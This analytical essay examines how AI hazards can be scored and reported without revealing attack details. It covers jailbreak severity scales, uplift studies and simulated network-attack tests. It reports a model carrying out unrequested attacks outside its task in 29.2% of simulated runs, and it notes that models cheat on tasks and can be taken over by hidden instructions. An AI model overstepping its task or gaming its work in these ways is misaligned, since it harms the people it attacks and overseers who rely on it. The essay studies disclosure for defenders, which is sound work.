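The string also fits many flaws. According to Mell and colleagues, the NVD held 73,446 flaws with version 3.1 scores in January 2021, and 9,979 of them had exactly this string. Learning that a flaw has this string gives an attacker about 3 bits of information. Rarer strings give more, and one that only 163 flaws shared would give nearly 9. Because there are 2,592 possible combinations of base metrics, a string can give at most about 11 bits on average, and those bits describe the conditions of an attack more than its mechanism.

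This limit comes from the fixed vocabulary. A scorer who picks "low" or "high" from a list cannot accidentally reveal a file name or a telling phrase, as the writer of a free-text summary can. Because of the same restriction, readers of the Hyper-V notice had to guess at the details.

A more realistic risk is that attackers, like defenders, can sort a list of flaws by severity and start with the worst. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft drops fix for serious zero-day among 112 Patch Tuesday updates* (2020) reported that Chris Hass of the security company Automox expected attackers to start scanning for the Network File System service within days of the November 2020 release. But there is little sign in the 2025 figures that attackers simply work down the list. Of the 40 flaws that later entered the catalogue, 31 had scored below 9.8 or had no usable score. Attackers seem to care about things that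 a base score omits, such as how widely people use the software and whether working attack code exists.

Security teams accept the remaining risk largely because attackers can learn more from the repairs, as the experiment with Linux repairs showed. Huber criticised Microsoft on these grounds in 2020, saying that vague notices favoured attackers, who would reverse-engineer the updates anyway. Defenders also cannot install every update at once. Bailey noted that updates can cause outages that cost time and money, so administrators need some reason to install one before another.

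Publishing the vector string is less favourable to defenders when a notice comes out before the patch, which FIRST describes as the typical case. Attackers then have no updated files to compare with the old ones, and the string may be one of the few clues available. It still gives defenders some help, because they can see from "network" and "no privileges" that taking the service off the internet would help until a patch arrives.

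## Building a severity score for AI hazards

Security teams can score software flaws because the score describes a defined object, scorers agree on which attributes matter, thousands of past flaws let them check the results, and someone can usually repair the flaw afterwards. AI capabilities meet these conditions poorly, but jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) meet them better, which is probably why the newest scales grade jailbreaks.

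### Which conditions hold for an AI capability

A notice about a software flaw normally names a product and its versions. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives "versions 3.2.9 and earlier" as the typical form. A model's capability is harder to specify because it depends on the tools testers give the model, the effort they put in and the safeguards they leave on. The two versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested differed in their refusals, so a single score would have been wrong for one of them.

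Developers agree on some attributes, especially uplift, but not on how to measure them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question. OpenAI measures uplift in biology against the tools available in 2021, while the jailbreak scales measure it against whatever is available at the time of assessment.

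A severity score for computer crime can be checked against past cases. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored the risk of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. The least skilled users used about 16 distinct attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so security teams can hardly tell them apart any more by counting techniques. The riskier users often stood out by using AI in the harder, later stages of an attack. A score for biological weapons can't be checked this way because there is no known AI-assisted biological attack.

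The last condition is that a patch is available. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code, from a mitigation, which only reduces the damage. AI developers can mostly offer mitigations. When researchers reportedly got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). The filter did not remove the underlying ability from the model. A network administrator who sees a score of 9.8 can install an update, but members of the public have no such remedy when they read that a model is dangerous.

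### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of the most serious web security risks, is drafting an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 covers ten risks of AI agents, including misuse of an agent's tools and manipulation of its memory. According to Spektion, a security company, the scorer takes the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score as the minimum, then rates ten features of the agent that could make the flaw worse, called amplification factors. Lakera, another security company, says these include autonomy, memory and interaction with other agents.

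An earlier proposal under the same name, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System AIVSS*, used weights instead of a floor, with 0.25 for the base metrics, 0.45 for AI-specific ones and 0.30 for impact. If a flaw scored 9.8, 4 and 6 on these parts, a plain weighted average would be 2.45 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 6.05, a middling score for a flaw that CVSS grades Critical. The floor prevents that, but if the final score stops at 10, as in CVSS, all ten amplification factors together can add only 0.2 to this flaw.

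AIVSS is little use for the hazards in most public warnings. Spektion says a scorer needs a published entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, and there is no entry for a model that helps novices plan a biological attack. Each organisation also calculates the AI-specific part of the score itself, so a publisher has no single figure to print. According to an unofficial reference page, *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, formal validation of the factor weights is unfinished.

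### The Global Risk Index for biological tools

In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, graded specialised software for biologists, such as programs that design proteins. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the assessors defined eight categories of tool, found 1,131 tools and chose 57 of the most advanced. They rated each of the 57 on its capabilities relevant to misuse and on its maturity and availability, then combined the ratings into a single score.

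RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* places 13 tools in the Red band, which signals high concern, and 15 in Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. Zakaria lists no immediate action for the other 29. According to RAND, several Red tools can, for example, predict mutations that might let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. At least eight of the Red tools (over 60%) are open source.

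Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't name the 57 tools. Readers can learn that nearly a quarter of the most advanced tools worry the assessors, but a laboratory cannot find out whether it uses one of them, and a tool's developer cannot publicly dispute the rating.

A Red rating also doesn't show that a tool is dangerous, only that it should be examined more closely. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that testing such tools directly, for instance by designing a new virus and measuring its virulence, would probably be too dangerous and costly, and suggests surveying the published literature instead.

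### Two scales for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyberattacks. It asked for comments by 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then. The table is based on the Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
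| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Attacks about as well as the model would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Experts have to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

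The first two axes measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The Forum adds the severity and likelihood scores to get a final rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how low or high the rating can go. Without those limits, a weak, widely known trick scoring 1, 3, 3 and 3 would total 10 and outrank a powerful, secret one scoring 3, 1, 1 and 1. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the capability gain is 0 unless the model does it better than they do.

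Anthropic had proposed a very similar scale in the summer, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The scorer adds up scores on four axes much like the Forum's, but assigns CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero. Scorers may then raise the level, for example when a repair is unlikely soon, but not lower it. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means three, CJS-4 is 27 times as serious as CJS-1, which readers would not guess from the numbers.

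Anthropic's worked example uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The score depends on what other tools can do at the time, so it needs a date.

A moving baseline can also favour the company whose model is under review. On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers allegedly got Fable 5 to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Resilient Cyber reports that much weaker models could do the same in Anthropic's own tests, which would put the capability gain at or near zero. Anthropic announced the idea of the scale on 30 June, when it said Fable 5 was returning. The rule is still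 sensible, but the government evidently thought the finding was more serious than the scale would have rated it.

Resilient Cyber warns that a severity scale owned by the companies it grades will struggle for credibility, and would rather see OWASP or a similar body run it. Its author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. The article adds that the same jailbreak poses different risks, and calls for different responses, in a customer-service chatbot and in a model with access to a company's production systems. The author expects that most organisations will not adjust scores for such differences themselves, because most never did so for CVSS.

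On Anthropic's scale, a technique scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the maximum score if it is public. A warning that reveals too much about a technique can therefore raise the severity it reports.

### Grading incidents

Events that have already happened are easier to grade because someone can count the damage. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre rates cyber incidents from 1 to 5 based on the total loss and the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000, according to IT Brew (2025). AI incidents could be graded the same way without revealing the attack method. Each grade would come too late to warn anyone about the incident itself, but a collection of graded incidents could supply the past cases that a capability score lacks.

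A US policy proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI models and test the levels against real incidents. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would require particular safeguards, as biosafety levels do for laboratories that handle pathogens. Tying levels to safeguards partly makes up for the lack of a patch, since regulators and developers would know how to respond to a high level.

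### Six attributes for a capability

A capability's severity score could draw on six attributes. The existing scales cover uplift and, in some places, skill, but neither jailbreak scale has a separate axis for the scale of harm or for confidence.

| Attribute | Possible values | What a reader learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor skill needed | Expert team, trained individual, novice | How many people could do harm | Whether someone with their skills has a chance |
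| Uplift | None, some or large, against a dated baseline | Whether the model changes anything | That a named model beats the tools they have |
| Scale of harm | Bands of deaths or money | Whether dozens or thousands are at risk | Almost nothing, since the class implies it |
| Reversibility | Developer can withdraw access, or cannot | Whether anyone can still undo the release | That a downloaded model will stay available |
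| Safeguards | Untested, tested by the developer, tested by outsiders; held or failed | How much of the ability the public can reach | Which product to try, if the safeguards failed |
| Confidence | Cannot be ruled out, suspected, shown | How far to trust the other five | Whether an attempt is likely to be wasted |

A severity score needs separate entries for two kinds of attacker skill. Anthropic distinguishes skill in the attacker's own field from skill in getting answers out of a model, and a jailbreak can require a lot of one and little of the other. If a warning describes the attacker only as a "novice," readers can't tell which kind of skill the attacker lacks.

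The safeguards attribute is the most useful to an attacker, so a writer should leave it out, or state only who did the testing, until the developer has closed any gap. Reversibility is more awkward because telling readers that nobody can recall an open model also tells attackers that they can take their time. But attackers who download models already know that, and many readers don't.

Combining the six into one number makes the warning shorter, but it causes three problems.

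### Multiplying guesses

Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that someone attempts a biological attack in a given year, a 2% chance that its model turns a failed attempt into a successful one, and 5,000 deaths if that happens. The product is 10 expected deaths a year, but a score of "10.0" would hide how uncertain that figure is. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 6.7 (3 to the power √3), so it could be anywhere from 1.5 to 67. If the estimates are all too high or all too low, the range widens to between 0.4 and 270.

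Adding component scores instead of multiplying them makes the errors smaller but leaves some false precision. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores each jailbreak from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* adds four components, weighted at 25, 15, 30 and 30 percent, and includes a worked example that comes to 6.95. Changing one of the 30 percent components by a tenth of its range moves the total by 0.3, so the second decimal place is not meaningful.

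The remedy is to publish the attributes separately and give the expected harm as a broad band, such as "between 1 and 100 deaths a year". Readers then cannot easily compare hazards, and two hazards whose expected harm differs tenfold can fall in the same band, a weakness RAND's disclosure grid shares.

### Scores that are too close together

Jailbreak scales could produce as many ties as CVSS does at 9.8. Four axes scored from 0 to 3 allow 256 combinations, but adding the scores gives only 13 possible totals, and 44 of the combinations add up to 6. Company thresholds already produce ties. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol all Critical for cybersecurity, and it has no higher grade for a much more capable model.

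Publishing the four axis scores next to the total, as FIRST requires with a vector string, lets readers distinguish jailbreaks that have the same total. The axis scores give an attacker at most 8 bits of information, mostly about how good a technique is and little about what it is. Adding a grade above Critical would distinguish the strongest models, but "Critical" would then mean something different in older warnings than in new ones.

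### Rankings that serve attackers

A severity score that helps defenders find the worst hazards also helps attackers find them, so RAND and its partner were probably right not to name the 13 Red tools. With the names, anyone looking for a dangerous tool could have ignored the other 1,118, which would have cut the search about 87-fold. Judging a biological tool takes expertise, so the list would have saved an attacker a lot of work, and nobody could have withdrawn the open-source tools on it.

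FAR.AI, a research organisation, made the opposite choice in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) names four leading models and ranks them by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It jailbroke each of the other two for under $300, and the cheapest single area to jailbreak cost $24.

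Without the ranking, an attacker could have found the weak models by spending $300 on each of the four, or $1,200 in total, so the ranking saved little money. The attention hazard seems larger, since "$24" may interest people who would never have tried, much as talk of easy weapons interested Zawahiri. But customers and regulators learned of a difference that no developer had an incentive to publish. The two weaker companies also had reason to improve, which they can do because they control access to their models.

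That last condition is often not met. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* argues that outside researchers need effective channels for reporting jailbreaks to developers. Without them, an evaluator cannot easily give a company time to repair a model before publishing the ranking.

The risk also depends on what the ranking measures. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker names models at both ends of the scale. Publishing how often a model cheats on its tasks doesn't help a weapon-maker, but publishing how often hidden instructions can take over a model, which ranged from 2.3% to 94.3%, could help an attacker choose targets. Companies that run the weakest model on their own computers need that figure too, and Gray Swan's co-founder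 Zico Kolter hopes that publishing the results will start a "race to the top" on safety.

An evaluator can wait to name models until their developers have repaired them, but customers stay exposed in the meantime, and waiting does nothing for open models that people have already downloaded. If the evaluator names only the safest products, readers can work out the others when there are few products to choose from. RAND's planned successor to its index, the Risk Index Observatory, will publish summaries online and reserve detailed assessments for trusted government audiences. This keeps the list of worst tools from attackers, but also from the universities and companies that use those tools.

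## Reporting test results as numbers without the test's dangerous content

A test score records what happened when a model, or a person using one, attempted something, whereas a severity score depends on someone's judgement of a hazard. An outsider with the same test could therefore check a test score. It comes just before method among the five levels of detail because testers often have to write sensitive questions or build a realistic target to get it. A reader can learn almost none of that material from the score. One run of a 107-question test has only 108 possible scores, so the result gives a reader less than 7 bits of information, and that information is about how good the model is.

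The 107-question test is real. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that Beam, a model anyone can download, answered 52% of the questions correctly. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's collection of practical problems that virologists meet in the laboratory. The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Someone who saw only "52%" might wrongly compare it to a coin flip or a barely passed exam.

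### What a score needs beside it

Each VCT question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. Random guessing would succeed between once in 16 and once in 1,024 attempts, so a score of 52% is far above chance.

Human experts scored 21.1% on the same questions. That baseline also needs explaining, because readers may wonder why experts got four in five questions wrong. The questions are very hard. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts on tests of this kind had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. It also cites a 2025 finding by VCT's developers that the leading model of the time beat 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own sub-fields.

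The fewer questions a test has, the more luck affects the score. Reflection AI ran the test three times. With 107 questions, the margin of error on 52% is about 5 to 10 percentage points, depending on how consistently the model answers the same question. Beam's 31-point lead over the experts is much too large to be luck. Its tie for third place among 13 open models is a weaker finding, since the leader was only 4.4 points ahead.

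Safeguards can lower a model's test score without reducing its ability. Reflection AI scored refusals as wrong answers on the VCT, so the result doesn't show how many questions Beam refused. On another biology test, where the company did count refusals, Beam declined 4.9% of the time, so refusals probably had little effect on its VCT score. The effect could be large for a model that refuses most questions about viruses, and its low score would then reassure readers about an ability that a jailbreak might expose.

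Scores also depend on how much effort testers put in. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote the STREAM reporting standard, one model averages 47.3% under ordinary conditions and 63.7% when testers add supporting software, allow more computing time and keep the best of five answers.

Finally, someone has to decide before the test which score would change the developer's plans. Otherwise the developer can explain away any result. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", although Beam scored more than twice as high as the experts. The rating compares Beam with other open models, several of which did just as well. Similarly, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than its earlier model Mythos 5. McCaslin and colleagues warn that relying on such comparisons has a "ratcheting" effect, where each model can look acceptable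 next to the last one while the whole series becomes dangerous.

### The 28 criteria of STREAM

STREAM covers all of these points. Its criteria fall into six groups, and the first includes the threat-model statement that a hazard label also needs.

| Group | Number of criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What the test measures, which scores would count for or against a dangerous ability, and an example question |
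| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote and checked the answers, and who or what did the grading |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards active, and how testers tried to bring out the model's best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | A representative score, its uncertainty and the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
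| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did, who they were and what help they had, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time available to think, and any disagreements |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives to each other. Six of the nine criteria in the second group apply only when a person or a model grades free-form answers. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has 20 to meet.

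A grader gives 1 point for each criterion the developer satisfied, 0.5 for each it partly satisfied and 0 otherwise. A developer must meet all of a criterion's minimum requirements to get half a point, and a longer list to get full credit. McCaslin and colleagues consider anything short of full marks insufficient for independent scrutiny. They tried a late draft on two recent model reports with five graders and then clarified the wording, but they don't report how often the graders agreed.

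High marks for reporting do not mean that a model is safe or that the test was good. A developer can earn all the points by fully describing a badly designed test, because readers then have enough information to see its flaws. Only information in the developer's own report counts, so the developer has to include expert scores even if the researchers who built the test already published them. Readers of a public warning benefit from the same rule, since few of them will look up the original paper.

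The example question is the requirement most likely to reveal something dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues let developers black out major parts of it, and they illustrate this with an invented question about modifying a pathogen. The pathogen, the trait, the genes and the steps of the sample answer are all blacked out, but the developer still gives the approximate length of the missing passages (about 600 words for one, 450 for another) and the question's difficulty (54th percentile). A reader can tell that the test required long, practical answers, which are harder to produce than correct multiple-choice answers.

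Even this version still outlines what a complete answer has to cover. Evaluators might want that, but a public warning doesn't need it. A general reader learns nearly as much from "The model had to write laboratory instructions of about a thousand words, and this question was of average difficulty."

STREAM presents the 60% threshold from its novice example as a two-row table. Scores in one row are strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and scores in the other call for further testing, so the test alone can't show that a model has the ability. For full credit, a developer must also state whether it fixed the score ranges before running the test.

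A second invented example combines several results. The developer would raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions held, including that the model improved novices' success by 30 percentage points or more. It told the British and American government institutes about this rule before testing. Publishing such a rule carries little risk, because knowing what would raise a company's risk rating does not help anyone build a weapon.

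### Grading the Beam result

Reflection AI's report serves as a system card, so we can test the rubric on its VCT entry. The table covers only the five criteria that matter most to readers of a warning. The rules leave some room for interpretation, so another grader might assign different grades.

| STREAM criterion | What Reflection AI published | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 107 of the test's 279, because the other 172 need images | 1 |
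| Safeguards active | A general account of Beam's safety training, but nothing in the biology methods on attempts to get around refusals | 0 |
| Uncertainty | Three runs, with no interval in the text | 0 |
| Human performance | The experts' 21.1%, without an interval or any account of how their test differed from Beam's | 0.5 |
| Scores that count for or against the ability | A caution that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to misuse it from start to finish, but no score ranges | 0.5 |

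The total is 2 out of 5. Uncertainty gets a zero even though the company reported the number of runs, because that number counts only toward full credit and earns nothing without an interval. A lenient grader might give half a point for safeguards, since readers can guess that the safety training was in place.

The missing information about safeguards matters more for Beam than for a model that stays on a company's servers. People who download a model can try to train out its refusals, so they are interested in what it can do without refusals.

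The missing interval, threshold and sentence on refusals would not have helped an attacker, and including them would have taken about 50 words. Secrecy about hazards can explain why a developer keeps its test questions private, but not omissions like these.

### Beginners in a real laboratory

A high VCT score shows that a model can answer a virologist's questions, but not that a beginner would know what to ask or could carry out the answers in practice. To test this, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless one.

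The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to a group that had the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. Both groups received safety training and four hours of training on how to use AI models, but no other instruction. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

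Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This comparison, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance as the main result, showed no benefit from AI. But the people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

After the trial, the researchers fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% chance that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62. A value of 1 would mean AI had no effect, and a value below 1 would mean it lowered the success rate.

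A company's press office could therefore truthfully write that AI made no difference, or that it made beginners about 40% more successful. The first is the better headline because it reports the measure the researchers chose before they saw any data. But readers could easily read too much into it, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

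The ratio can also mislead if nobody mentions how rare success was. For the core tasks, the model's estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.32. Since 6.6% of participants succeeded without AI, that would mean about two more successes per hundred people. A public warning could report the result in two sentences: "In summer 2025, 4 of 77 beginners using AI finished a difficult series of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of 76 using only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit."

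A reader can conclude that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, and that they probably did not increase success on a typical task by more than a factor of about 2.6. The trial is much weaker evidence about current models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

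### Why a test on a computer gives a bigger number

Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested models of the same generation and got a far more alarming result. Their participants answered written questions or solved biology problems on a computer, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

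The lower end of that interval is just above 2.62, the upper end of the laboratory study's interval. The two studies are compatible because one measured correct answers and the other measured living cells and working samples. AI models evidently helped far more with answering correctly. A warning that quotes only the factor of four exaggerates what a beginner could do, but a reader who knows only the laboratory result might miss how much easier the planning has become.

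The larger figure also rests on fewer people than it seems to. All the written test results came from ten participants without a science background, who switched between working with and without AI. Another 47 participants, who had programming experience, did the long computer tasks. The ten each answered many questions, which gives plenty of data, but if they were unusual, the result may not hold for other people.

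Both studies suggest that people could have gotten more out of the models. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI working alone often did better than a novice using it. In the laboratory study, heavier users did no better than lighter ones on the one task where the researchers compared them, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The uplift from a given model will therefore probably grow as people learn to use it, even if the model doesn't change.

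### Simulated computer attacks

Testers can watch a model attempt an entire computer intrusion by itself in a simulated network. AISI, the British government institute, reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI later recorded 12 successes in 12 attempts for GPT-6.2 Astra, and even that result is consistent with a true rate of about 74%. Small samples are understandable because long simulations are expensive to repeat, but a writer should print "3 of 10" rather than "30%", which suggests more precision than there is.

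A 30% success rate per attempt gives an attacker an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, if nothing stops the attacker in between. In a real network, an alarm might well go off after the first failure. A warning should therefore state whether anyone or anything was watching for intruders on the simulated network, a detail that attackers cannot use.

The number of steps shows readers that the model kept going through a long task, without revealing what the steps were. A writer can also give the average number of steps completed, which is more informative than a count of full successes when these are rare, as the laboratory trial showed. Naming the step where the model usually failed would be a mistake, since a human expert could then take over at that point.

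The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that, in AISI's September 2026 figures, the model carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested the new model with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks turned off.

Unlike Mythos Preview's result, which measures what a model can do when asked, these percentages measure what a model does without being asked. The newer model overstepped between four and five times as often in the situations that AISI set up. The result does not mean that 29% of ordinary sessions with GPT-6 Astra end in an attack, because testers choose situations in which misbehaviour is possible and tempting. The two percentages could come from 14 and 3 runs out of 48, or from 140 and 30 out of 480. The difference would be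 much more certain in the second case, so a warning that uses such rates needs to include the number of runs.

### Epoch AI's objection to the biology tests

This reporting advice assumes that the test measures something worth knowing. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) doubted that much biology testing does. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and examined what eight companies had published about their biology tests. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models were already approaching perfect scores on most of the public ones. VCT was an exception, and Ho and Berg also thought it was a better indicator of real danger than its rivals because its questions are about practical laboratory know-how.

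A test on which every model does well can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Ho and Berg argued that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high one is "highly ambiguous", because benchmarks leave out so much of the real work. STREAM's two-row table has the same asymmetry, so once all new models fall in the second row, the result is always that more testing is needed.

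The other tests, on which models had not reached the ceiling, were often too poorly described to interpret. In Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, the internet-only group scored 25%, and the company set its threshold for serious concern at five times that, or 125%. That makes sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Ho and Berg could not find the range of possible scores in the system card. They accepted that the scoring guide might be hazardous to publish, but the range of scores hardly could be.

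Ho and Berg also thought that the companies' tests did not answer the objections of the most sceptical experts. These experts point out that making a weapon takes manual skills that people learn by doing, and a laboratory that is expensive to equip and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought that sceptics probably overstate the need for manual skills somewhat. On the need for a laboratory, they noted the reply that many people already have access to suitable facilities.

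Overall, they judged that the tests made it plausible that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but did not provide strong evidence of this. They still considered Anthropic "largely justified" in switching on its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said only that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous, and plausible danger is enough to support that claim.

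Whether one agrees with Anthropic's precautionary approach depends on who one thinks should bear the burden of proof. Anthropic adds safeguards when it is uncertain, so a mistake causes legitimate biologists some inconvenience, whereas a mistake could lead to a weapon if a company had to prove the danger first. The approach has a weakness, however. Once a test can no longer clear any model, it stops affecting the decision, and a warning based on it would read the same for every new release.

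The critique is from June 2025, and later results support it. On a SecureBio test about human pathogens from July 2026, all 13 open models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%. A score of 31% is better than the median expert's, so "better than experts" no longer distinguishes one model from another. VCT still leaves room for higher scores, since the best of the 13 reached only 56.4% on the text questions, and SecureBio has reported a pre-release model that beat every other model it had tested.

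Hong and colleagues have since run the kind of laboratory trial that Ho and Berg called for. It tested manual skill directly and found that one task, which experts had expected to be hard because of the skill it required, was easier for beginners than they had thought. The researchers provided the laboratory, so the trial did not test whether people could obtain one. Ho and Berg had predicted that such trials would struggle to test this, and that they might be too short to reflect what a determined attacker could do.

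### What the numbers can give away

An attacker learns little from a single score, but a table of scores ranks the models, which has the same drawback as a public list of the worst biological tools. Reflection AI's report compares 13 named open models on a series of biology tests, and the same chapter shows how often each model refuses high-risk requests. Three of the 13, including Beam, refused more than 60% of them, while the other ten refused 35.9% or less. A reader with bad intentions could compare the two kinds of chart to look for a model that scores well on biology and seldom refuses.

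Reflection AI had a reason to name the other models, since its claim that Beam adds little risk depends on what people can already download. A public warning can make the same claim without the names: "Beam scored 48.5% on general molecular biology. Twelve other models that anyone can download scored between 43% and 59%, and a score of 33% is better than the median expert's." Some outside evaluators have left out model names, and Ho and Berg complained that this left them unable to compare one company's model with another's. That comparison matters less to customers, since few choose a model for its knowledge of viruses.

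Separate scores for each test can also show which part of a harmful task a model is best at. Beam's rank among the 13 models ranges from first on one biology test to eleventh on another, so the breakdown shows where its advice is most useful. Reporting only an overall average would hide that from attackers, but it would also hide a dangerously high score from everyone else. As a compromise, a writer can report the average and say that the model beat experts on some tests, without naming the subjects.

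Hong and colleagues published which laboratory task improved most with AI and which one the models handled badly. In the invented trial, those facts went to a restricted group. Their choice is easier to defend than it looks, because the tasks were routine skills and the models were about to be out of date. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts also assessed the risks of publishing and authorised it. A developer about to release a new model would have a weaker case for publishing the same breakdown.

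The most awkward numbers to report are a model's scores with and without its safeguards. Honest readers need both, since the first applies to the product as released and the second applies if the safeguards fail. But the gap between them also measures what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards. In a related result, Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

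If people can already download a model, attackers learn little from its score without safeguards that they could not find out by testing it themselves. When a model runs only on a company's servers, the developer can publish how that score compares with the human baseline, such as "above the average expert", and give the exact figure to an outside evaluator.

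## How AI developers' threat-intelligence reports describe misuse

Besides testing their models, AI companies can see what people with bad intentions ask the models to do, and since 2024 several have described this in threat-intelligence reports. Security companies had written such reports about hackers for years. AI developers face an unusual problem in deciding how much detail about attack methods to publish, because they often hold the whole conversation in which an attacker worked out what to do.

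OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish threat-intelligence reports. One of the longest is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations fall into seven areas, including computer intrusion, propaganda, fraud, weapons and biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* calls the report the company's most detailed account of misuse.

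### One case from each company

Anthropic's case about a radio station in the Central African Republic has nearly all the usual parts. The company calls the actor GTG-04001 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for actors it has seen abusing AI) and describes a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, who directed the station's pro-Russian output. Anthropic "assessed" that this person was the local media coordinator for Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group. "Assessed" indicates a judgement but not how strong the evidence is. In another case, about Russian state media, Anthropic wrote that it had "high confidence".

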